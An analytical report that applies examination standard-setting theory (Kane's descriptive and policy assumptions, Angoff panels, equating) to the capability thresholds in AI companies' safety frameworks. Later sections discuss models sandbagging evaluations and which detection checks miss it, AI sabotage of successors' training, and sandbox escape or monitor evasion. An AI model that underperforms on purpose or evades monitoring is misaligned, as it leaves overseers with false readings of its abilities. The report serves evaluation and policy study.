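# How Well Frontier AI Companies Justify Their Capability Thresholds, Judged by the Standards Used for Examination Passing Scores

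## Passing scores, capability thresholds and the evidence each needs

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which an AI developer commits to adding stronger safeguards or stopping. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Under one common threshold, the company promises extra protections once a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. People at the company chose where to set that threshold, and could have set it at slight help or at help for trained virologists. They also had to choose which test results would show that a model had crossed it.

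Examining boards make similar choices. A board that licenses lawyers or accountants has to pick the lowest score that earns a licence, and a small shift in that score can change many people's careers. Specialists in educational measurement have argued for decades about what could justify the choice. They still sort the evidence using a scheme from Michael Kane, who directed research for the organisation that develops much of the American bar exam.

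### How a panel sets a passing score

In The Bar Examiner, a magazine for people who run bar exams, Kane (2002) distinguished the performance standard from the cut score. The performance standard describes in words what a person who just passes can do. For a bar exam, it would describe readiness to practise law. The cut score, or passing score, is the number on the test's scale that represents that description. Standard setting is the organised procedure a board uses to choose the number, usually with a panel of trained judges.

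The most widely used procedure comes from a suggestion William Angoff made in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the passing score. In Kane's illustration, the average estimates for a four-question exam are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which sum to 2, so a candidate needs two right answers to pass.

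Panellists disagree about where to set a passing score. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 2025), a teaching text first published in 1996, gives the ratings of 13 judges on a ten-question test. Each judge pictured 100 barely competent candidates and estimated how many would get each question right. The judges' averages ran from 57 to 82 per cent in the first round and from 63 to 79 in the second. The overall average moved from 72.6 to 73.8 per cent, which rounds up to a cut score of eight questions out of ten. On a test this short the remaining disagreement hardly matters, since the most lenient judge alone would have set the cut score at seven. On a 100-question exam the same spread would amount to 16 questions.

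Some other methods start from people instead of questions. In the borderline-group method, panellists pick out real candidates they consider barely competent, and those candidates' median score becomes the cut score. In the contrasting-groups method, panellists sort candidates into competent and not competent, and the organisers look for the score that best separates the two groups. Kane preferred methods like these for licensing exams, because practitioners have experience of judging actual work but little of guessing how an imaginary person would answer a test question. Angoff's method remains in wide use despite harsher criticism. Cizek recounts that a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called it "fundamentally flawed", on evidence that panellists could not form a stable picture of the borderline candidate.

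### Kane's two assumptions

Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, argued that anyone who treats a pass as a sign of competence relies on two assumptions. The descriptive assumption is that the passing score matches the performance standard, so that people who score above it are likely to meet the standard and people who score below it are not. The policy assumption is that the performance standard is reasonable for the decision it serves.

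Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If a board defined readiness to practise as the ability to argue a case before the Supreme Court, a skilled panel might translate that definition accurately into a cut score. The descriptive assumption would then be true, but the policy assumption would be false, because the exam would shut out thousands of lawyers who could competently draft a will or handle a house sale. If the board's definition were sensible but the panel careless, the descriptive assumption would be the false one.

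Kane thought it was worse to leave unclear what a successful candidate must be able to do than to be uncertain about the exact passing score. Without a clear requirement, a board has no basis for choosing even a rough number. His example was a lifeguard, who must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person. People who accept that requirement may still disagree about how far and how fast the lifeguard must swim, and how heavy a person they must be able to bring back, but a board can tolerate some of that uncertainty.

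### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Procedural evidence is evidence about how a line was set. It covers who sat on the panel, how the organisers chose the panellists, whether they understood the task and whether anyone wrote down what happened. Kane later restated the idea in a chapter of Blömeke and Gustafsson's *Standard Setting in Education* (2017), adding the fit between the method and the test, the feedback that judges received and their confidence in the result.

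Procedural evidence supports both assumptions, but only weakly. Good training makes it more likely that the number matches the description. If the people affected by the decision get a proper hearing, and a body with the authority to decide then adopts the standard, there is some reason to think the description itself is sensible. (A panel only recommends a cut score, which the licensing body can adjust or reject.) Kane held that procedural evidence can discredit a standard but cannot justify one alone. That seems right, because a committee can follow a careful procedure and still set the wrong standard.

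Internal evidence is evidence that the judgments behind a passing score or threshold are consistent and would come out much the same if repeated. The obvious checks compare judges with one another, one panel with another, and estimates of difficulty with the share of candidates who got each question right. The standard deviation of the averages of the 13 judges above fell from 6.9 points to 4.65 between rounds. Dividing 4.65 by the square root of 13 gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is roughly how much the panel's average would vary if the board drew new panels of the same size from the same pool. But that formula assumes the judges are independent, and they are not once they have seen one another's ratings. Cizek pointed out that ratings may converge simply because one person dominated the discussion.

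Consistency is evidence for the descriptive assumption but almost none for the policy assumption. Thirteen judges can agree to within a point on which score represents a foolish standard. Disagreement is more informative, because a panel that cannot reproduce its own score has not tied that score to any description.

External evidence comes from outside the setting procedure: other methods, standards set by other bodies, or real outcomes. A second method that produces the same score supports the descriptive assumption, as would a finding that people who narrowly passed do adequate work. Only external evidence can rigorously test the policy assumption, because it includes the effects on the public and the candidates once the standard is in force. Kane thought it especially important where the stakes are high and people contest the standard. Its value depends on the quality of the outside measure,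 and good measures are hard to find for many exams. For example, people who fail the bar exam do not go on to practise, so nobody can observe how well they would have done.

The three kinds of evidence can disagree. In *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, Pitoniak (2002) had two panels, each of eight accountants, try two newer methods on questions from the American accountancy licensing exam. In the Direct Consensus method, panellists estimated how many questions in a small group a borderline candidate would get right, then discussed the total and tried to agree on it. In the Item Cluster method, they graded patterns of candidates' answers on a six-point scale. The Item Cluster method was more consistent, giving similar cut scores in both panels, which Direct Consensus did not. But the cut scores from Direct Consensus implied pass rates closer to those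 the real exam usually produced, while the Item Cluster cut scores were low. Panellists also preferred the Direct Consensus procedure, and they reported making little use of the full answer patterns on which the Item Cluster method depends.

### Why nobody discovers a standard

As Kane and Kane (2018) put it, a passing score does not exist until some group develops it. Few specialists now share the assumption of early work on cut scores that a true passing score exists and a panel can estimate it, like the average height of a population. Competence in law runs along a continuum with no natural gap between incompetence and competence, and a candidate one point below the line is practically indistinguishable from a candidate one point above. The useful question for a board is whether its score achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks.

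In 1978 the statistician Gene Glass argued that standards are arbitrary because they rest on judgment, and that it was "wishful thinking" to build large testing programmes on them. His opponents agreed that standards are arbitrary in the sense that somebody has to exercise judgment, but replied that judgment need not be capricious. Their reply works only if there is some way to tell a reasoned judgment from a capricious one, and Kane's later writing is largely an attempt to provide one.

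One of his examples is body weight. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body-mass index at which an adult counts as overweight, which reclassified almost 30 million Americans as overweight. The committee that chose the new figure could have set it slightly higher or lower, but its choice was constrained by a large body of clinical research linking higher body-mass indexes to heart disease and diabetes.

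Kane generalised the point with the dose-response curve, a graph of how much effect a drug has at each dose. The drug has little benefit below some dose, and above a higher one, taking more adds only side effects. The data set these lower and upper bounds, and a committee has to use its judgment between them. The distance between the bounds varies a lot. In Blömeke and Gustafsson's volume, he cited research on exercise in which people who managed 150 minutes of moderate activity a week had 31 per cent lower mortality. Mortality was 37 per cent lower at two to three times that amount and 39 per cent lower at three to five times, after which the curve was flat. The evidence therefore rules out zero but leaves a defensible range from 150 minutes to 750.

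Harm on each side limits where a licensing exam's passing score can be set. If the score is too low, clients suffer from bad lawyers, and if it is too high, capable people lose a career and the public pays more for legal help. Even a modest increase can fall mainly on one demographic group if that group's scores cluster near the passing score. Kane and two co-authors called the aim of avoiding both errors the "Goldilocks Criteria".

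By this measure, some standards are better than others. If a job regularly involves lifting 50-pound objects, a requirement to lift 50 pounds has an obvious basis. American courts threw out many height and weight minimums for police officers and firefighters because employers could not show that these had much to do with the work. Kane placed the mathematics requirement for high school graduation among the weaker standards. Everyone would like graduates to know more mathematics, but their later lives differ so much that no particular risk or task determines how much is enough. The better standards rest on a specific requirement and a specific danger in falling short of it.

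### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A few of them had done so before the summit.

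These promises were voluntary at first, but governments have since written parts of them into rules. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached.

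Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a disaster. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model and commits to testing whether its models are getting close to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get the model to do.

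Reaching a threshold can also commit a company to halting a model's release or development. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for withholding release and eight set conditions for stopping development. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development for one at its "Critical" level. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

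### Threshold, tolerance and cut-off

Discussions of these frameworks often use "threshold" for three different things. One is risk tolerance, the most risk a company says it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, a hypothetical company's board might accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

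The company's staff then work out how such an attack could happen. They conclude that the risk would exceed the board's figure once a model could guide a biology undergraduate through the whole production of a known pathogen. This description is the capability threshold. Nobody can safely test it directly, so the staff write 200 questions about laboratory work and decide to treat a model that answers 70 per cent correctly as having reached the threshold. The 70 per cent is the evaluation cut-off. A cut-off can also be a body of results that experts weigh together, rather than a single number.

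The capability threshold corresponds to the licensing exam's performance standard, and the evaluation cut-off corresponds to its cut score. The descriptive assumption becomes the claim that a score of 70 per cent really does separate models that could guide the undergraduate from those that could not. The policy assumption becomes the claim that this ability, rather than some lesser one, is the right point at which to demand stronger safeguards. The risk tolerance has no exact equivalent in an exam, though it plays a similar role to "protecting the public" for a licensing board. Stating it as a number can make the policy assumption much easier to check. The match is imperfect in other ways too, partly because an AI model, unlike an exam candidate, is not drawn from a population that examiners know well.

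A company can change any of the three without changing the others. It might replace the 200 questions with harder ones and set a new pass mark, while the ability it is worried about stays the same. It might keep the test and rewrite the description. Companies also differ in which of the three they publish. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so where they draw the line depends in large part on the evaluation cut-off. Microsoft says it describes its thresholds qualitatively to stay flexible while the science of measuring these risks is still young.

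## How examination criteria apply to AI thresholds, and where the comparison fails

In this comparison, a capability threshold corresponds to a performance standard, an evaluation cut-off to a cut score, and the AI model to the candidate. The borderline candidate whom an Angoff panel has to imagine corresponds to a model that only just has the dangerous ability. The panel corresponds to the staff and outside experts who choose the cut-off, and the licensing board to whoever at the company has the authority to adopt it.

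A lawyer who passes the bar exam gains the right to practise, but a company whose model reaches a capability threshold takes on new costs and may have to delay the release. The company therefore has a reason to prefer a threshold that is hard to reach, whereas a licensing board has no such stake in any one candidate. The company also sets the threshold, builds the model and often evaluates it.

This report infers these correspondences, and the questions that follow from them, from Kane's scheme; neither Kane nor the AI companies proposed them. The nearest published work concerns ordinary benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's later account of validity to machine-learning benchmarks. In that account, researchers validate a particular interpretation of a score, not the test itself. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) is closer to standard setting.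 It describes a method for choosing a pass mark on a metric of a language model's answers, based on stakeholders' tolerance for risk and statistical tools that compare scores with known right and wrong answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of models known to be dangerous or safe, so the method cannot be applied directly to capability thresholds.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies Kane's warning about weak links in a chain of reasoning to AI evidence that different groups produce separately. Capability thresholds depend on such a chain. A score has to show that the model has an ability, the ability has to make an attack more likely, and the extra risk has to exceed what the company will accept. Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Sometimes the steps do not connect. For example, a test of whether a model can advise trained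 virologists does little to support a threat model about novices.

### Questions for a safety framework

Each kind of evidence raises separate questions about the capability threshold and the evaluation cut-off. Questions about the threshold concern the policy assumption, and those about the cut-off concern the descriptive assumption.

| Evidence | Capability threshold | Evaluation cut-off |
|---|---|---|
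| Procedural | Who chose this level of ability? Did anyone outside the company have a say? Is there a record of the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them? | By what method did the company choose the test result? Did it do so before testing the model? |
| Internal | Would a second group of experts, given the same threat model, choose the same level? | Would a second group, or the same group six months later, reach the same verdict from the same results? |
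| External | Do other companies, governments or risk estimates put the line in about the same place? | Do other tests of the ability, including trials with people, sort models the same way? |

There is no settled answer to how much agreement is enough. AI researchers often borrow a scale from behavioural science on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.61 counts as "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation, and proposes a minimum of 0.67 on a related measure for exploratory work. A verdict that decides whether a company must add safeguards should presumably require more agreement than that.

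### Bounding a threshold from above and below

Kane's dose-response argument suggests what good external evidence for a capability threshold would look like. How much room the data leave for a committee's judgment depends on how steeply the response climbs. In Blömeke and Gustafsson's volume, Kane drew three S-shaped curves, each centred on a dose of 30. The standard formula for such a curve is

response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(dose − 30)))

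where *a* sets the steepness. With *a* at 2, the response goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum between doses of about 29 and 31, so the data practically choose the dose. With *a* at 0.2, the same climb stretches from 19 to 41. With *a* at 0.05, the response is already 18 per cent at a dose of zero and still only 82 per cent at 60, which leaves a committee free to defend almost anything. Kane thought that test scores probably resemble the flattest curve, although people talk about passing scores as if they had the steepest.

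A committee can narrow a wide range by looking at more outcomes. If a drug's benefit rises gradually between doses of 19 and 41 but some patients start to die at 40, the upper bound falls to 40 or a little less. The committee then chooses a dose within the remaining range based on the stakes. Kane expected committees to choose a dose near the top for a drug that treats a fatal disease and has mild side effects, and near the bottom for a pain reliever that carries a risk of death.

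In AI, the dose is the model's ability and the response is the harm people could do with an unprotected model. The threshold has to be below the ability at which that harm exceeds the company's risk tolerance, which sets the upper bound. The lower bound comes from the drawbacks of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that abilities that advance drug discovery may also lower the barriers to biological weapons. Restrictions at a level where a model adds nothing to an attacker's chances would hamper researchers without improving safety. Gekker, Segal and colleagues add in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that if evaluations are too strict, people may have stopped trusting them by the time a real danger appears.

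The curve may be steep where an attack requires every one of several steps to succeed. Suppose a novice has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of four steps but only a 2 per cent chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is about 1 per cent. If a model raises the chance at the fifth step to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises to about 46 per cent. The ability to remove such a bottleneck is a natural place for a threshold, and it fits Kane's preference for standards tied to a specific requirement and a specific danger. If a model instead helps a little at every step, harm may rise more gradually, with no obvious point at which to set a threshold.

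Drawing the curve at all is the hard part. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm, but found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a number.

### Published advice on capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Koessler and colleagues considered risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They also thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk limits. This bears on the policy assumption, because a company that sets its own limit is deciding how much danger the public should bear. *Evaluating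 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, asks companies to state the limit separately from their capability indicators.

Gekker and colleagues at the evaluation firm Pattern Labs listed three properties that a capability threshold must have. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. It should correspond strongly to the threat model, with some reason to think that an AI model at that level makes the threat more likely. Experts looking at the results should also be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

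Gekker and colleagues' worked example concerns software developers who attack critical infrastructure from inside the organisation they work for. Many such networks are monitored, so malicious code that basic security products would catch would probably do no damage. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to write code that moves through the network with a high probability of evading standard security products. The reasoning is open to dispute, but it ties the threshold to a specific danger. Gekker and colleagues offered their list as practitioners' advice and left experimental validation to future work. One way to test the third property would be to give the same results to two separate groups of experts and compare their verdicts.

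They also wanted experts to settle their disagreements while designing the evaluation, because a dispute over finished results does far more damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a similar reason for setting thresholds in advance, which is that decisions about safety measures may otherwise become more ad hoc. In Blömeke and Gustafsson's volume, the educational measurement specialists Wilson and Santelices went further. They criticised the habit of choosing a cut score only after a test exists, and wanted experts to decide where the thresholds should be before anyone develops the test.

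*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives the most specific advice on evaluation cut-offs. To earn full credit, a company must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, briefly justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the evaluation. *STREAM* considers cut-offs strongest when they either "rule in" a capability or "rule out" one with high confidence. For example, a very poor result on a very easy test may rule a capability out. A company could set one cut-off of each kind and treat scores in between as a reason for more testing. Licensing boards rarely have that option, because each candidate has to pass or fail.

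The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers choose these cut-offs. Some use the performance of human experts as a reference and are reassured if novices using the model perform well below it. Others run realistic simulations of an attack and identify which scores on a cheaper test correspond to success in the simulation. Where direct evidence is scarce, experts use their judgment and add a safety margin. The comparison with experts assumes that novices who perform well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk. That assumption is about where danger begins, so even perfect measurement of the model would not test it.

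### Too few candidates

Many candidates score above and below the passing score on a bar exam, but a company has only a few models, many of them closely related. If none has reached the threshold, the company has no model above it to compare with those below. The borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods need real candidates, so a company cannot use them on its models. It also cannot check a cut-off against the usual pass rate.

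Angoff's method asks judges to picture a borderline candidate, so it needs no real ones, but a borderline AI model is probably even harder to picture than a borderline lawyer. Kane observed in The Bar Examiner that one candidate may be especially skilful at one activity and lacking in another, which makes a single overall judgment difficult. AI models can be even more uneven, solving hard problems and then failing a rephrased easy one.

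Part of the answer is to treat people, rather than the model, as the candidates. In most misuse threat models the danger comes from a person using a model, and there are many people to test. Researchers can have novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. Another part is to compare a new model with one already judged safe enough to release, as in assessments the Frontier Model Forum describes. But any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one, and the comparison offers little reassurance about a model that is stronger than all its predecessors.

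### A moving test and a moving candidate

Companies replace their tests as models master them, so a cut-off may last only a few months. Licensing boards cannot reuse the same questions forever either, so they use equating, which *Equating a Pass-Fail Score* (Bechger, Koops and Partchev, 2026) describes as finding a threshold on a new test that is equivalent to the threshold on an older reference test. An AI company could do something similar by running its older models on both tests and finding the new score that divides them the same way the old cut-off did. This works only if the two tests measure the same thing. A company that replaces a multiple-choice quiz with a week-long laboratory exercise needs a new standard-setting procedure.

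An AI model can also become more capable after it is assessed, because people keep finding better ways to prompt it and better tools to connect it to, often soon after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time. Licensing boards do not face this problem, since a new way of asking questions would not make a lawyer much more competent.

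Even a single test on a single day is less stable than an exam. Classical test theory, the traditional model of exam scores, treats a score as true ability plus random error:

score = θ + ε

where θ is the ability and the errors ε average zero. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption. The wording of a question, the settings that control how the model generates text and the surrounding context can each shift the score systematically:

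score = θ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε

Running the same test again under the same conditions averages out ε but leaves the other terms unchanged, so a company could get the same wrong result ten times. To show that a cut-off gives a stable verdict, evaluators have to vary the wording, settings and context, which examiners seldom need to do for human candidates.

### Candidates that do not try

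Exam theory also assumes that candidates want to pass. A model may refuse questions because of its safety training, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The company also has an incentive not to try very hard to bring out the model's full ability.

A false score can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold without undermining the reasons for setting the threshold there. To detect false scores, evaluators can test a version of the model with weaker refusals, train it further on the dangerous task, or look at the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a model that fails easy questions while passing much harder ones is behaving surprisingly, even if its total score looks ordinary. But this check would miss a model that underperformed by failing only the hardest questions, because that pattern looks normal.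 High scores are therefore more trustworthy than low ones, provided that the questions did not leak into the training data. A claim that a model falls below a threshold needs separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

### Harm depends on more than ability

The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares each attacker to someone climbing a ladder with some rungs already in place. The model adds rungs, and whether it adds enough depends on how many were missing. The danger also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through the company's servers, below 1 for access restricted to approved users, and possibly above 1 when anyone may download the weights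 and remove the safeguards.

One possible objection is that a threshold should not depend on ability alone. The usual reply is to set two thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a threshold for abilities that could enable extreme harm if the model had no safeguards from a later threshold for deciding whether the model with safeguards is safe enough to release. The comparison with exams fits the first much better, because the second also depends on the safeguards and on society's defences. Even the first is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of user, the form of access and what people could already do without the model.

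The last item, the baseline, can move without anyone noticing. Suppose a company adds safeguards only if a model raises novices' success rate by more than five percentage points over whatever tools are already available, including earlier models. If each new model adds three points, five releases will raise the rate by 15 points without any model reaching the threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but a company may find one hard to keep if its competitors adopt weaker safeguards. Kane wanted standards applied consistently over time until somebody openly revises them. A baseline that moves with each release fails that requirement, even though the threshold's wording stays the same.

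### Alarms and verdicts

A licensing exam determines whether a candidate is qualified, but a capability threshold may be closer to a warning, which is useful even if it is sometimes a false alarm. The Forum's reports support this reading because they treat an enabling capability as a sign of heightened risk that may warrant closer assessment, not as a guarantee of harm. They also note that developers may deliberately send too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous one would be worse. On this view, it is unfair to demand proof that every model above the threshold is dangerous.

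The objection is right about that, and Kane's framework can accommodate it. When one kind of error is far worse than the other, the committee should choose a point near the safer end of the range. A company then has to show that models just below the line are safe enough without extra safeguards, but not that models just above it are dangerous. However, precaution alone cannot justify a particular threshold, because it would equally support any lower one. The company still has to explain why it did not set the threshold lower.

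### Which criteria survive

The procedural questions apply to AI thresholds unchanged, as does the question of whether two groups of experts would reach the same verdict. A company can answer the procedural questions as easily as a licensing board can, and its stake in the outcome makes the judges' independence more important. Evidence that scores are consistent has to be adapted to cover different wordings, settings and prompting methods, and to include some check that the model performed as well as it could. The descriptive assumption, that scores above the line indicate the capability and scores below it indicate its absence, becomes more demanding for scores below the line than for those above it.

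Agreement with other companies' thresholds still counts as external evidence, but that evidence is weaker if the companies borrowed their wording from one another. Trials with people and simulated attacks have to substitute for most data on real outcomes, because thresholds are meant to make companies act before a catastrophe happens.

Pass rates cannot serve as a check on AI thresholds, and neither can methods that need a population of borderline models. Direct evidence of what would have happened under the opposite decision is also mostly unavailable. People who fail the bar exam do not go on to practice law, so no one sees how they would have performed. Similarly, a company that adds safeguards at a threshold never learns what the model would have done without them.

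## Where the published thresholds sit and what reasons the companies give

AI companies usually explain why an ability is dangerous. They less often explain why stronger safeguards should begin at one level of that ability rather than at a slightly lower or higher one, even though the policy assumption depends on that explanation.

Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its most serious thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses models against the existing levels.

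### Anthropic on weapons and sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. It does not promise to adopt the industry-wide safeguards if other developers don't, because it believes that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

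Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not explain why it chose this level of training over none or a doctorate, or how much help is significant. It comes closest to giving a reason in a 2025 entry in the policy's changelog, where it explains a security rule by writing that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model. That fits a threshold based on a common qualification, since millions of people have a science degree, but Anthropic does not make this argument.

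Anthropic's higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model reaches it when a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred. With the model, the team could design, test and spread a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic bases the threshold on the scarcity of expertise, which it calls "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons.

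If expertise is the main barrier, the threshold is well placed, because harm would rise steeply once a model removed that barrier. Anthropic also compares the team's chances with what it could have done using the best AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline that avoids risk creep. But Anthropic gives no evidence in the policy that expertise is the main barrier. The threshold may be too low if production or testing is just as hard, and it is too high if recent graduates could manage without the specialist, given somewhat weaker help from a model.

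The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's main example is a model used inside an AI company, which could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic can justify setting the bar as low as plausibility because crossing it requires little of a developer at first. The developer may begin with a simple argument that the model lacks the ability, and needs a stronger one as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

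Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, but does not explain why cyberattacks are not among them.

### When AI progress doubles

Anthropic's fourth threshold is the ability to fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. Its reasons are that current models are probably strongest there, that progress is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

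A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

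"Double" is easy to misread, because AI progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's illustration, developers use three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls effective scaleup, is

3 × 3 = 9 times a year

At double the rate, a year brings as much progress as two ordinary years:

9 × 9 = 81 times a year

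Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, from *g* to *g*². If the ordinary gain is 9 times a year, a gain of 18 times a year is only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate, because log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3.

The requirement is even more demanding if automation speeds up only the algorithms. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold to reach a combined 81-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not necessarily double the rate of progress.

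Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI keeps up a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed. If the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3 without AI's help, but automated research kept it at 9, progress would be more than twice as fast as it would have been without the models. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend would be steady and might well stay steady. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI, which then speeds up that work further.

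This is a real argument against a lower threshold, one of the few in any framework. It explains why Anthropic looks for an overall acceleration, but not why the acceleration has to be a doubling rather than a 50 per cent increase, or why replacement staff may cost five times as much rather than twice as much. The argument also assumes that the danger comes mainly from further acceleration, but a company whose models did most of its research at the old pace might already struggle to supervise it. Anthropic partly allows for this, suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. It concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

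The policy contains no evaluation cut-offs for any of the four thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. It gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because, it said, they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. This flexibility leaves much to judgment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

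### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI gives most of its reasons in the description of the "associated risk" next to each threshold.

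OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is judged against what someone could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's reason for the threshold is that terrorist attacks using known agents would become significantly more likely and more frequent. But attacks would also become more likely if a model helped trained biologists make a known agent. The framework does not explain why the High threshold covers only novices. One possible reason is that experts need less help and are few in number, but OpenAI does not give it.

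OpenAI classes a model as Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities consider most dangerous, such as smallpox. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without a human. OpenAI says it is concerned that this could kill millions of people and that society has few defences against it. That is a strong reason not to set the threshold any higher, but it would equally support a lower one, at which a model could take an expert most of the way.

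OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI argues that a large increase in the volume of existing attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It adds that a model able to escape its sandbox (the isolated environment where the company runs it) or evade monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. Like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, this one is based on removing a bottleneck, but the framework gives no estimate of how large an increase in attacks defenders could absorb.

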